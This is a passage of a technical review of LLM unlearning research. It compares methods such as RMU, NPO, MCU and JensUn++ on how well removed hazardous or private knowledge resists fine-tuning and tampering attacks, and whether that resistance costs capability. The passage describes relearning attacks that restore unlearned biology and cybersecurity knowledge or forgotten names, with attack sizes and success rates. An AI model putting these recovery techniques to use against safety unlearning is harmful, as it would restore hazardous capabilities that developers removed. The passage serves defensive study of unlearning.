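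A sweep also can't show the effect of changing parts of the network that its method doesn't change. Making RMU stronger, for example, usually just changes the same few layers more. If the knowledge survives in other layers, the curve will stay flat however strong RMU is made, and a method that changed those layers might have a different curve.

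## Experiments that widen or reword the forget set

A developer can also unlearn more aggressively by expanding the forget set. This might leave less for an attacker to recover, but it might also remove more neighbouring knowledge. The expansion can add more examples of the same material, more wordings of the same facts, or more topics, and the evidence for the three is very uneven.

### More examples

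Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, shrank the forget set rather than widening it. They unlearned Zephyr-7B on small random samples of the WMDP texts, training for more epochs on smaller samples. The 5% figures below are averages over five samples.

| Model | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 58.5% |
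| RMU, full forget set | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| RMU, 5% of it | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| NPO, full forget set | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| NPO, 5% of it | 27.5% | 54.1% |

Unlearning with 5% of the texts removed about as much as unlearning with all of them, which Pal and colleagues call a coreset effect. Selecting the 5% deliberately, for instance by taking the texts the model had memorised best, worked little or no better than choosing them at random. With only 1% of the texts, RMU needed more than 70 epochs to match its usual single epoch on the full set. Seventy epochs on 1% of the texts equal 0.7 of an epoch on the full set, so RMU needed a similar amount of training but far fewer different texts.

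Pal and colleagues then had a language model pick out the keywords in each sample and unlearned on those alone. This achieved most of the effect, which suggests that the WMDP articles share a small vocabulary and that adding more of them does little to broaden the forget set.

The extra examples may still slow and limit recovery during fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned their NPO models on up to 600 examples of GSM8K or of AG News, a set of news articles. In some pairings, most clearly biology unlearning followed by GSM8K, the models unlearned on small samples recovered faster and further than the full-set model. They suggest that fine-tuning overcomes unlearning when the attacker's dataset is larger than the forget set.

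Capability loss could also explain the gap. NPO on the full biology set lowered MMLU by 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 points on the 5% samples, so the more robust model also lost more capability. That would fit a tradeoff between robustness and utility. However, NPO on the 10% samples lowered MMLU by 7.8 points on average, with a wide spread, so the loss did not rise steadily with the size of the forget set. A fair test would match the models on MMLU before attacking them.

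The possible weakness is specific to attacks that change the weights. When Pal and colleagues used optimised prompts instead, the attack raised biology accuracy by 21.8 points in RMU models unlearned on the full forget set and by 20.7 points in those unlearned on 5% of it.

### More wordings

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten answers even when the new data contain none of them. Researchers call this benign relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that it depends more on the new data sharing a sentence form with the forgotten material than on their sharing a topic, which is a common explanation.

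They used a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name, each time in nearly the same words. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- **Same topic, different form:** other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
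- **Same form, different topic:** full-name questions about authors the model was meant to remember.

To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

On average, the same-form set scored 0.45 against the test questions and the same-topic set scored 0.23, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. Two other measures, based on grammar, gave the same order.

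The table gives the share of test questions for which the model produced the exact forgotten name.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same topic | Same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Training on the same-topic questions restored nothing, even though they contain the forgotten names. As a control for the same-form questions, which contain none of those names, Yoon and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to an oracle model trained without the ten authors, and it never produced a forgotten name. The names that the unlearned model produced after this fine-tuning must therefore have survived in its weights. The same-form set was also the stronger attack against all three unlearning methods they tried: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model to match its original outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set.

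Their explanation starts from the rigid form of TOFU's answers. Most of the words in "The full name of the author is ..." are a template, and only the name is secret. Yoon and colleagues compared the average loss on the two parts:

$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio kept rising during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the template more than the name. Fine-tuning on other full-name questions then restored the template, and the name came back with it. A direct test supports this account. Given the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

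Their remedy, syntactic diversification, rewords the forget set before unlearning. GPT-4o paraphrased each name question several times, and the researchers discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. One question became "A prominent writer came into the world in Tel Aviv on May 25, 1930", followed by a request for the name. The average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form attack set fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

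After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the same-form attack recovered no names. Adding steps helped much less with the original wording. In a related test, going from 31 to 50 unlearning steps lowered recovery only from 80% to between 60% and 70%. When the model was unlearned on the reworded questions, supplying the opening of the answer also became less effective, with success falling to 30% at step 25 and to zero after that.

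Rewording also made forgetting faster and reduced the capability cost. Each score below is the average of three measures: overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, and how probable it is relative to false ones.

| Knowledge to keep | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

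Yoon and colleagues attribute the better scores to faster forgetting, which takes fewer steps and so does less damage. Both models were badly damaged, however. Even the reworded model gave the correct answers about the remaining authors an average probability of only 0.06. Yoon and colleagues also don't give a step count for the utility scores, so the less damaged model may not be the same checkpoint as the robust one.

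The drop in recovery from 70% to zero is also limited evidence of robustness. There were only ten authors to forget, so each name changes the recovery rate by about ten percentage points. The attack also kept the original sentence form, which the reworded forget set was designed to move away from. An attacker who knew about the defence could fine-tune on name questions in many forms, and this result doesn't show how well the model would resist that attack.

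### Shared topic or shared form

The main evidence for the topic explanation comes from BLUR, a benchmark Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built to test unlearning when forget and retain material overlap. BLUR changes the attacker's data and the test prompts, not the forget set. It therefore shows what a narrow forget set leaves exposed, but it can't show directly whether a broader one helps.

For each of three benchmarks, they prepared fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter knowledge, these were passages about the character, general text about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum filler. They scored recovery by how much of the original model's answer reappeared, from 0 to 1. These are the results for gradient ascent, with RWKU being a benchmark about 200 famous people:

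| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| RWKU | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on more relevant text restores more of the unlearned knowledge. They also write that every kind of text improved the score, but on RWKU the filler text lowered it for all three methods they tested.

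Yoon and colleagues dispute the ranking because the three texts differ in length. Hu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, so longer texts got more update steps. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for each text and recorded the best score at any step. The advantage of the high-relevance text largely disappeared, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two. The high-relevance Harry Potter text also gives his date of birth, which is one of the test questions, so some of its original advantage probably came from the model learning answers from the text rather than recovering forgotten knowledge.

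This correction weakens the case that topic is the cause, but it doesn't establish that sentence form is the cause in BLUR. On Harry Potter, the similarity scores for the three texts were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. If Latin filler scores 0.18 against English trivia, then 0.18 is roughly the score for unrelated text, and differences of 0.01 can't explain much.

Yoon and colleagues' tests outside TOFU are also harder to interpret. In one, they fine-tuned a model that had unlearned Harry Potter on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. Scores for answer quality sometimes rose above those of the original model, which recovery alone can't explain, so the model was probably also learning to answer questions better. In another, they fine-tuned on a biochemistry passage from the WMDP forget set after replacing its key terms with nonsense. This restored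 nearly all the forgotten answers after about 24 steps. But the altered passage kept the enzyme's name, ACE, and several phrases about what it does, so it shared vocabulary with the original as well as form.

The two positions are compatible if relearning reverses whatever unlearning mainly suppressed. In TOFU's name questions, unlearning mainly suppressed a sentence template, and training on questions with the same template reversed the unlearning. In WMDP, where keywords alone produce most of the unlearning, the main thing suppressed may be technical vocabulary, and text on a related subject would then be the better attack. Yoon and colleagues' measurements on TOFU fit this reading, because gradients from the same-form set were much more closely aligned with those from the forgotten questions. Nobody has yet run the full test, which would vary topic and form independently on both benchmarks,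 using the same number of steps.

BLUR also reveals a capability loss that standard tests miss. When Hu and colleagues put a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, the part of the retain answer that survived gradient ascent fell from 0.31 to 0.14 on Harry Potter and from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP. They give no matching score for the original model, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. In a second test, they replaced wrong options in MMLU questions with terms from the forget texts. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB barely changed.

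### Drawing the boundary more precisely

A forget set can also be too narrow in some respects and too broad in others. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a dataset called SUITE to measure both errors. For each topic, such as the 1986 Challenger disaster, they listed 25 facts and asked about each in three ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the disaster, and an indirect question requires the model to work out which event is meant. They counted a fact as known if any of the many phrasings elicited it.

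One experiment used two training sets to unlearn the Challenger disaster in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the narrow set, the forget questions are all direct and the retain questions are about other space missions. The wide set adds reverse forget questions, as well as retain questions about the shuttle itself, unrelated subjects in the same sentence forms, other uses of the word "Challenger", and general knowledge.

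| Method | Facts still known, narrow | Facts still known, wide | Retained accuracy, narrow | Retained accuracy, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

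Wider coverage improved forgetting for every method except RMU, and it improved retained accuracy for every method except NPO. Stronger updates do not explain the gain, since gradient difference, for example, used a tenth of the learning rate on the wide set. For RMU, raising the learning rate could not replace wider coverage. At the highest rate that Peleg and colleagues tried, the model could still recall 76% of the facts, while MMLU accuracy had dropped from 58.0% to 23.5%.

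After narrow training with NPO, the model no longer answered most direct questions correctly but could still answer 92% of the reverse ones. This complicates the TOFU result, because Yoon and colleagues' same-topic questions mostly gave an author's name and asked for other details, whereas the test gave other details and asked for the name. The direction of the question changed along with its form, so direction may account for some of the difference between the two attacks.

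Narrow training also removed too much. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle that did not concern the disaster, and most of the methods reduced this to zero. RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger". Peleg and colleagues reduce such errors by pairing each forget question with a retain question of the same form. Suppressing the shared template then raises the retain loss, so the method has to target the fact. Yoon and colleagues address the same problem by varying the template in the forget set.

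The comparison between narrow and wide training doesn't include a fine-tuning attack, so it shows that wide training improves forgetting but not whether it slows relearning. The wide set changes both the forget and retain questions, so the comparison also can't show which change helped.

Peleg and colleagues did test relearning for their new method, JensUn++. Unlike JensUn, it teaches the model a complete refusal, and it also trains the model to refuse after part of the true answer has already appeared. Without that second feature, 48% of the facts were still known, although the training loss had fallen almost to zero. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss at each step, with g_f and g_r as the gradients of the forget and retain losses on the model's output scores and ε a very small constant:

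$$L = \lambda_f \, \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon} \, L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The rescaling keeps the forget loss from dominating early in training. Without it, the method needed a learning rate about 13 times as high to forget everything. Both versions scored 0% on the facts before relearning, and retained accuracy was 50.5% with rescaling and 49.8% without. After relearning, 16% of the facts returned with rescaling and 44% without. The difference is only seven facts out of 25, from one topic and one model, but it suggests that the same forgetting can be easier to reverse when the training that produced it was more forceful.

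### More topics

Peleg and colleagues also unlearned four topics, either together or one after another. In the sequential runs on the Llama model, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts known on average, and retained accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. The model still knew 0% of the facts from the first three topics after unlearning the fourth. Each later stage is further fine-tuning that could have revived earlier topics, but it also trains the model to refuse, so it is a mild attack. In the joint runs, they fine-tuned the models on the retain questions, and JensUn++ left the lowest share of facts known afterwards in all three models tested.

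These experiments compare methods on the same four topics. They don't compare relearning after one topic with relearning after four, so they don't show whether adding topics protects the first from relearning. Xu and colleagues' hundred-request runs vary the amount to forget, but those models had collapsed. A usable test would hold constant the target facts, the number of updates per fact and the MMLU loss, add neighbouring topics to the forget set, and then attack with held-out facts, as in retraining on T.

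So far, rewording is the only way of broadening the forget set with direct evidence that it slows relearning, and it also lowered the capability cost. That evidence comes from one small benchmark whose questions follow an unusually rigid template. A forget set of varied articles, like WMDP's, may have no single template to break, so rewording could achieve much less there.

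## Comparisons across unlearning methods

A developer can also keep the same forget set and change the unlearning method. Papers that introduce a method usually compare it with several others, and many report each model's MMLU score and its accuracy on the unlearned knowledge after a fine-tuning attack. If robustness trades off against utility, the methods with the highest capability costs should have the lowest post-attack accuracy.

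### The MCU comparison

Xiao and colleagues tested every method in their main comparison on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, against the same attack, so their results are a good test of this prediction. They combined two forget losses with two add-ons.

One loss is RMU. The other is MLP Breaking, the loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR, which turns the output h of each MLP module away from the direction of its original output h₀:

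$$L_{\text{MLP Breaking}} = E_f\left[\sum_t \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\langle h(t), h_0(t)\rangle}{\|h_0(t)\|^2}\right)\right]$$

For each token t, the fraction is 1 when the output is unchanged and 0 when it is at a right angle to the original. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so moving the output past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

The first add-on, CIR, removes widely shared directions from each weight update. The second, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes them from the activations before computing the loss. Xiao and colleagues find the average activation on the forget set and the K − 1 directions in which activations vary most around it, and subtract all K:

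$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle \, v_k$$

Here v₀ is the direction of the average and the other v's are the directions of greatest variation, all of length 1. The loss then applies mainly to the remaining, minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning often undid more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, but far less along the minor ones.

The table shows how many MMLU points each model lost from the original model's 65.1%, and its accuracy on held-out facts after a retraining-on-T attack. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years, a set of dated twentieth-century events.

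| Method | Cyber: MMLU lost | Cyber: after attack | Biology: MMLU lost | Biology: after attack | Years: MMLU lost | Years: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 12.3 | 54.6% | 19.6 | 49.8% | 8.3 | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 15.8 | 53.9% | 18.6 | 48.7% | 13.1 | 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 1.0 | 50.5% | 1.4 | 47.6% | 8.0 | 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 0.4 | 43.3% | 1.6 | 39.5% | 7.9 | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 3.3 | 55.8% | 6.4 | 58.8% | 4.3 | 51.5% |
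| MLP Breaking + MCU | 4.7 | 52.0% | 4.8 | 57.5% | 3.6 | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 0.1 | 37.2% | 0.3 | 29.7% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 0.4 | 31.6% | 0.6 | 26.4% | 1.3 | 30.9% |

On cybersecurity, RMU lowered MMLU by 12.3 points, and the fine-tuning attack restored accuracy to 54.6%, close to the original. MLP Breaking with both add-ons lowered MMLU by 0.4 points, and the attack restored accuracy to only 31.6%. Across the eight rows, the Pearson correlation between MMLU loss and post-attack accuracy is about 0.62 on cybersecurity, 0.46 on biology and 0.45 on Years. A frontier between capability and resistance to fine-tuning would produce negative correlations, but all three are positive.

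These correlations deserve little weight. The eight rows reuse the same two losses and two add-ons, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 would run from about −0.15 to 0.92. CIR also accounts for much of the pattern, because adding it lowered both the capability cost and the post-attack accuracy in every case. The four rows without CIR show no consistent relation, with correlations of zero on cybersecurity, −0.97 on biology and 0.46 on Years.

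The biology result is the best support for a frontier in this table. Plain RMU lost 13 points more MMLU than plain MLP Breaking and recovered 9 points less. Xiao and colleagues' full results include two older methods that fit the same pattern. Gradient ascent lost 9.0 points and recovered to 69.0%, NPO lost 13.2 and recovered to 66.7%, and RMU lost 19.6 and recovered to 49.8%. (Gradient ascent finished above the original model's 64.0%, probably because the attack also improves performance on this kind of question.)

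On cybersecurity, the same three methods lost 3.8, 4.5 and 12.3 points and recovered to 57.0%, 57.1% and 54.6%, so recovery barely fell as the capability loss grew. On both subjects, MLP Breaking with CIR lost at most 0.3 points and recovered much less than any of the three. On biology, the older methods may face a tradeoff between preserving capability and resisting recovery, but better methods can avoid it.

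### Differences in robustness at equal cost

Comparing rows with similar MMLU losses is more informative than correlating all eight. On Years, RMU lowers MMLU by about 8 points with or without CIR, but accuracy after the attack is 37.4% with CIR and 64.3% without. If capability loss determined robustness, these two models should have recovered about equally.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a control for MCU. Using MLP Breaking with CIR, they removed the same number of directions from the activations, but replaced the dominant ones with either a block of middle-ranked components or random directions. On cybersecurity, post-attack accuracy was 36.9% and 37.6% with these substitutes, compared with 31.6% for MCU, although MMLU differed by no more than half a point. On biology, the figures were 29.3% and 29.7%, compared with 26.4%. Removing the dominant directions therefore seems to make unlearning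 harder to reverse than removing the same number of other directions.

Xiao and colleagues also saved every epoch of two unlearning runs, one with MCU and one without, attacked each saved model, and compared pairs that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. On cybersecurity, post-attack accuracy was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it, and on biology it was 29.6% and 25.4%. The loss on Wikipedia text had barely changed in any of these models. However, the MCU run took 208 steps to reach the matching point on cybersecurity, compared with 96 without it. Some of the extra robustness may come from the longer training, as it did with JensUn, though in both cases the longer training did not visibly reduce capability.

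The individual differences are uncertain because the attack's held-out set contains only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions. When Xiao and colleagues varied K on biology, post-attack accuracy was 36.7% at K = 2 and 24.3% at K = 4, compared with 29.7% for the same method without MCU. MCU is unlikely to make unlearning easier to reverse at K = 2 but harder to reverse at K = 4, so part of this difference is probably noise. MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points across all the values of K tested, so capability cost did not cause the 12-point change in post-attack accuracy.

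The advantage also held under a stronger attack and on other models. For the attack, Xiao and colleagues trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the facts in T. The model unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR then recovered to 35.8% accuracy on cybersecurity, and adding MCU lowered this to 28.7%. An attacker who had the original model would not need the unlearned one, but the test shows that MCU does not only resist attacks on the model's output. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU lowered post-attack accuracy on cybersecurity by 6.0 and 5.3 points with almost no change in MMLU.

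### Eight methods and a fluency test

MCU's developers ran the comparisons above and measured capability mainly with MMLU. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of methods and also tested fluency. It used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and subjected each model to six kinds of tampering, including pruning weights, perturbing activations and several forms of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps.

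The table shows the result of the strongest tampering attack on each model. The original model scored 64% on MMLU and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the conversation test. The strongest attack raised its biology score only from 70% to 71%.

| Method | MMLU points lost | MT-Bench score | Biology accuracy after best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 12 | 1.3 | 67% |
| TAR (trained against simulated fine-tuning) | 10 | 1.2 | 36% |
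| RMU | 5 | 6.8 | 57% |
| RepNoise (adds noise to representations) | 5 | 7.1 | 65% |
| ELM (imitates a model with no expertise) | 5 | 7.6 | 71% |
| RMU + LAT (adversarial training on activations) | 4 | 7.1 | 64% |
| RR (the technique behind Circuit Breakers) | 3 | 7.6 | 66% |
| PB&J (projects activations) | 1 | 7.8 | 64% |

Across all eight methods, the correlation between MMLU loss and post-attack accuracy is −0.39. A tradeoff between capability and resistance to fine-tuning would predict this negative sign, but it depends entirely on TAR. Without TAR, the correlation is +0.20. The fall in MT-Bench score, a better measure of capability loss, has a stronger correlation with post-attack accuracy (−0.58), but this also becomes slightly positive (+0.12) when TAR is excluded.

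TAR shows that a model can be both much less capable and much more resistant to fine-tuning. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks that Che and colleagues tried on it raised its biology score by more than 10 points. They call this robustness "unremarkable" because the model could barely write fluent text.

The model unlearned with gradient difference was as incoherent as the TAR model and had lost slightly more MMLU accuracy, but an attack brought its biology score back to 67%. Losing fluency did not protect it, so TAR's robustness must come from something that gradient difference lacks, most likely the training against simulated fine-tuning. That training might also have caused TAR's capability loss, in which case the loss and the robustness share a cause and neither produced the other.

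Among the six methods that kept the model fluent, capability loss was unrelated to robustness. RMU, RepNoise and ELM each lowered MMLU by 5 points, but attacks brought the models back to 57%, 65% and 71% respectively. None of the six is robust. A single update on a batch of 64 examples raised biology accuracy by over 25 points in six of the eight methods.

The way Che and colleagues chose the models narrows the range of costs. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run, added a publicly released TAR model, and reported the checkpoint with the best score on this scale:

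$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in WMDP score}) - (\text{fall in utility})}{\text{original WMDP score} - \text{chance}}$$

Utility here is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams (a quarter). The score penalises capability loss but does not measure robustness to attack. If a method had produced a checkpoint that was more robust but lost more capability, this rule would probably have left it out of the table.

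### Open-ended tests of capability

A stronger case for a frontier comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They compared twelve methods on the same Llama model and sorted them into three families:

- **Divergence-driven methods**, such as gradient difference and NPO, push the model's output probabilities away from those of the original.
- **Representation-misalignment methods**, such as RMU, RR and TAR, disturb its internal activations.
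- **Rejection-based methods** train it to decline. One uses DPO (direct preference optimization), which rewards a refusal over the original answer.

Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests underestimate the damage that divergence-driven methods do to a model's capabilities. They also tested whether models could write answers, using GSM8K (school math problems) and IFEval (instruction following). NPO and RMU had similar averages on three multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse than RMU on GSM8K and IFEval.

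Their sample answers show the difference. When asked about a risk in synthesising virus genomes, the NPO model repeated one meaningless fragment, while the RMU model wrote an irrelevant phrase in ordinary English. Both had chosen the same wrong option in the multiple-choice version of the question, but NPO had pushed the scores of all four answer letters towards zero, whereas RMU had kept the scores at a normal size and changed their order.

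MMLU scores did reflect some of this loss. Fan and colleagues report that NPO scored 46% on MMLU and RMU scored 60%, with nearly equal accuracy on the hazardous questions (28% and 27%). Their multiple-choice average also includes TruthfulQA and MathQA, which may have masked the gap. The warning about multiple-choice averages is sound, but a developer who looked at MMLU alone would have noticed that NPO reduced general capability more than RMU did.

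They then fine-tuned the models either on the forget set (in-domain relearning, 100 steps of four examples each) or on unrelated tasks (out-of-domain fine-tuning, 250 steps of 32 examples each). Among methods with no special defence, the divergence-driven ones generally resisted in-domain relearning better than the other two families. They also reduced open-ended ability the most, so the trade-off between robustness and capability reappears when capability is measured on open-ended tasks, the better measure. TAR fits this pattern too, since it was more robust than RMU but clearly worse at open-ended tasks.

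The order can reverse under out-of-domain fine-tuning, where models unlearned with NPO recovered more hazardous knowledge than those unlearned with RMU. If losing capability itself protected against recovery, it should have helped against both kinds of fine-tuning. In-domain relearning is the more effective attack, so it matters more for deliberate misuse. But a developer worried about ordinary users would consider the other method safer.

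The in-domain result also depends on the attack. Fan and colleagues used the same learning rate and attack length for every method, but a model that can no longer write sentences may need longer to recover. Che and colleagues kept the most effective of several attacks, and models unlearned with gradient difference recovered more than those unlearned with RMU (67% against 57%). NPO models also recovered more than RMU models under Xiao and colleagues' much longer attack, on both biology and cybersecurity. In those experiments, however, RMU reduced MMLU accuracy more than NPO did, so the method that did more damage to capability was still harder to reverse.

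DPO kept its scores on open-ended tasks close to the original model's and was the most robust rejection-based method under out-of-domain fine-tuning. A strict tradeoff between capability and robustness would rule this out. But DPO's advantage did not consistently extend to in-domain relearning, so the result is only weak evidence that unlearning can be made robust without losing capability.

### Add-ons that change the update or the loss

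An add-on gives a cleaner comparison than two unrelated methods because the underlying loss stays the same. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, kept the loss and replaced the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the update to each weight separately. Their spectral update treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient matrix G into directions and their sizes, then gives all the directions the same size:

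$$G = U \Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W = -\eta \, U V^\top$$

Σ holds the sizes, and η is the learning rate. An exact calculation would take too long at every step, so they approximate it, most successfully with the SOAP optimiser. Equalising the sizes gives weak directions in the gradient as large a step as strong ones. This partly resembles MCU, which also moves the change away from the dominant directions.

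On WMDP, the spectral update lowered the capability cost of all three losses they tried. For Zephyr-7B, which started at 58.8% on MMLU, the results were:

| Loss | MMLU lost, AdamW | MMLU lost, spectral | Biology accuracy, AdamW | Biology accuracy, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 13.5 | 8.0 | 29.2% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 4.6 | 3.0 | 51.2% | 40.9% |
| RMU | 4.9 | 4.0 | 30.8% | 30.3% |

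Those accuracies were measured before any attack. Choi and colleagues tested relearning on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They unlearned a tenth of the data, then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of that portion. For all three losses, the spectral version ended with lower extraction strength, meaning the forgotten answers were harder to draw out. NPO with spectral updates also stayed close to the oracle model throughout the attack, which is more convincing evidence than a low score alone.

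For NPO and RMU, the gain in robustness came with little or no extra loss of utility. On the same forget set, utility on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.58 with spectral NPO and 0.59 with AdamW NPO in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.66 with both in the 3-billion-parameter model. With RMU, utility was 0.02 higher for the spectral version in each model. The gradient difference result is harder to interpret, because utility in the larger model fell from 0.63 with AdamW to 0.48 with the spectral version, but the AdamW version had forgotten almost nothing.

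Choi and colleagues suggest that RMU becomes more robust because the spectral update moves the activations on forget-set text further from their original values, so an attacker has more to undo. The activations on retained text moved about as far as they did with AdamW. If this explanation is right, a larger change to the model makes unlearning harder to reverse, provided that the extra change affects the unwanted knowledge.

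Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, found a similar gain that did cost capability. They measured how strongly a model prefers each correct word y of a forgotten answer to its best rival v:

$$m = \log p(y) - \log \max_{v \neq y} p(v)$$

One study applied fourteen unlearning methods to the TOFU benchmark on Llama-3 models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model still favoured the right answer by a wider margin than an oracle model that had never seen it. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, where the margin fell below the oracle's only because the model's general performance collapsed. For all fourteen methods, fine-tuning on just 20 of the forgotten examples substantially restored the model's knowledge of the rest.

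Yin and colleagues' add-on, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training. It keeps lowering the margin after most loss functions would have eased off, and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on unrelated instructions. With one fixed configuration, it improved robustness in every combination they tested. Average overlap with the correct answers after the attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that the main drawback is lower utility on retained material.

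This is better evidence for a frontier than the comparisons between unrelated methods, since the same models became both more robust and less capable. But the add-on far overshot the oracle. In the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the oracle's. The margin is a logarithm, so the odds of the correct word against its rival were typically more than ten trillion times lower. This overshoot might account for much of the capability loss. Running the add-on at several strengths would show whether a model that stops nearer the oracle keeps the robustness and more of its utility.

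### The confounding of method and cost

A method's design affects both its capability cost and its robustness, so a correlation across methods can't show what would happen if a developer accepted a larger loss with one of them. An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that a developer runs two methods, each at a weak and a strong setting:

| Method | Setting | MMLU points lost | Post-attack accuracy |
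|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 2 | 40% |
| A | Strong | 8 | 35% |
| B | Weak | 10 | 58% |
| B | Strong | 16 | 53% |

Across the four models, MMLU loss and post-attack accuracy have a correlation of +0.61, nearly the same as in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity results. Within each method, however, losing 6 more points of MMLU lowers post-attack accuracy by 5 points. The overall correlation is positive only because method A averages both less MMLU loss and lower post-attack accuracy than the other method. The correlation across methods can also be negative even when strengthening any one of them does not lower post-attack accuracy.

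The stopping rule adds to the problem. Xiao and colleagues trained each method until its accuracy on the forget set approached the 25% expected from guessing, as long as MMLU remained reasonable, and set a separate limit on general disruption for each. RMU raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 21% before reaching that point on cybersecurity, whereas MLP Breaking with CIR raised it by 0.1%. A method that separates the unwanted knowledge poorly has to train longer and do more damage to achieve the same forgetting. Poor separation may also make the unlearning easier to reverse by fine-tuning, so the two could occur together without the capability cost causing the reversal.

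Che and colleagues have already produced much of what a better test would need. They released 64 models, with eight checkpoints from each of eight methods, at increasing amounts of unlearning. A researcher could plot capability loss against post-attack accuracy separately for each method and check whether the eight slopes agree. They would have to tune the attack for each checkpoint, and the early checkpoints may have too little unlearning to be useful. Even so, this would separate a method's quality from the effect of applying it more strongly, which the published table of best checkpoints can't do.

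## Experiments that damage the network and then repair it

In most unlearning experiments, the method determines how much the weights change. A researcher can instead damage the weights by a chosen amount and then train the model until its other abilities return. This design separates damage from capability cost and provides the strongest evidence that robustness involves a tradeoff.

### Matching an oracle

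In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues began with a case without deliberate damage. They asked whether a model that behaves just like an oracle, which has never seen the forget set, also relearns that set as slowly as the oracle learns it.

They trained small models from scratch so that training real oracles would also be feasible. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, about 2 billion tokens in total. Korean was the knowledge to remove, so they trained its oracle on English alone. They trained a second model, with 300 million parameters, on the four basic operations of arithmetic, and its oracle on only addition and subtraction.

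They then trained the bilingual model to copy its oracle's output probabilities, using text in both languages. The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position t, given the preceding text:

$$L(\theta) = E_x\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This loss reaches zero only when the two models assign the same probability as each other to every possible next token. A second student started from random weights and had the same training. Both students' losses came close to zero.

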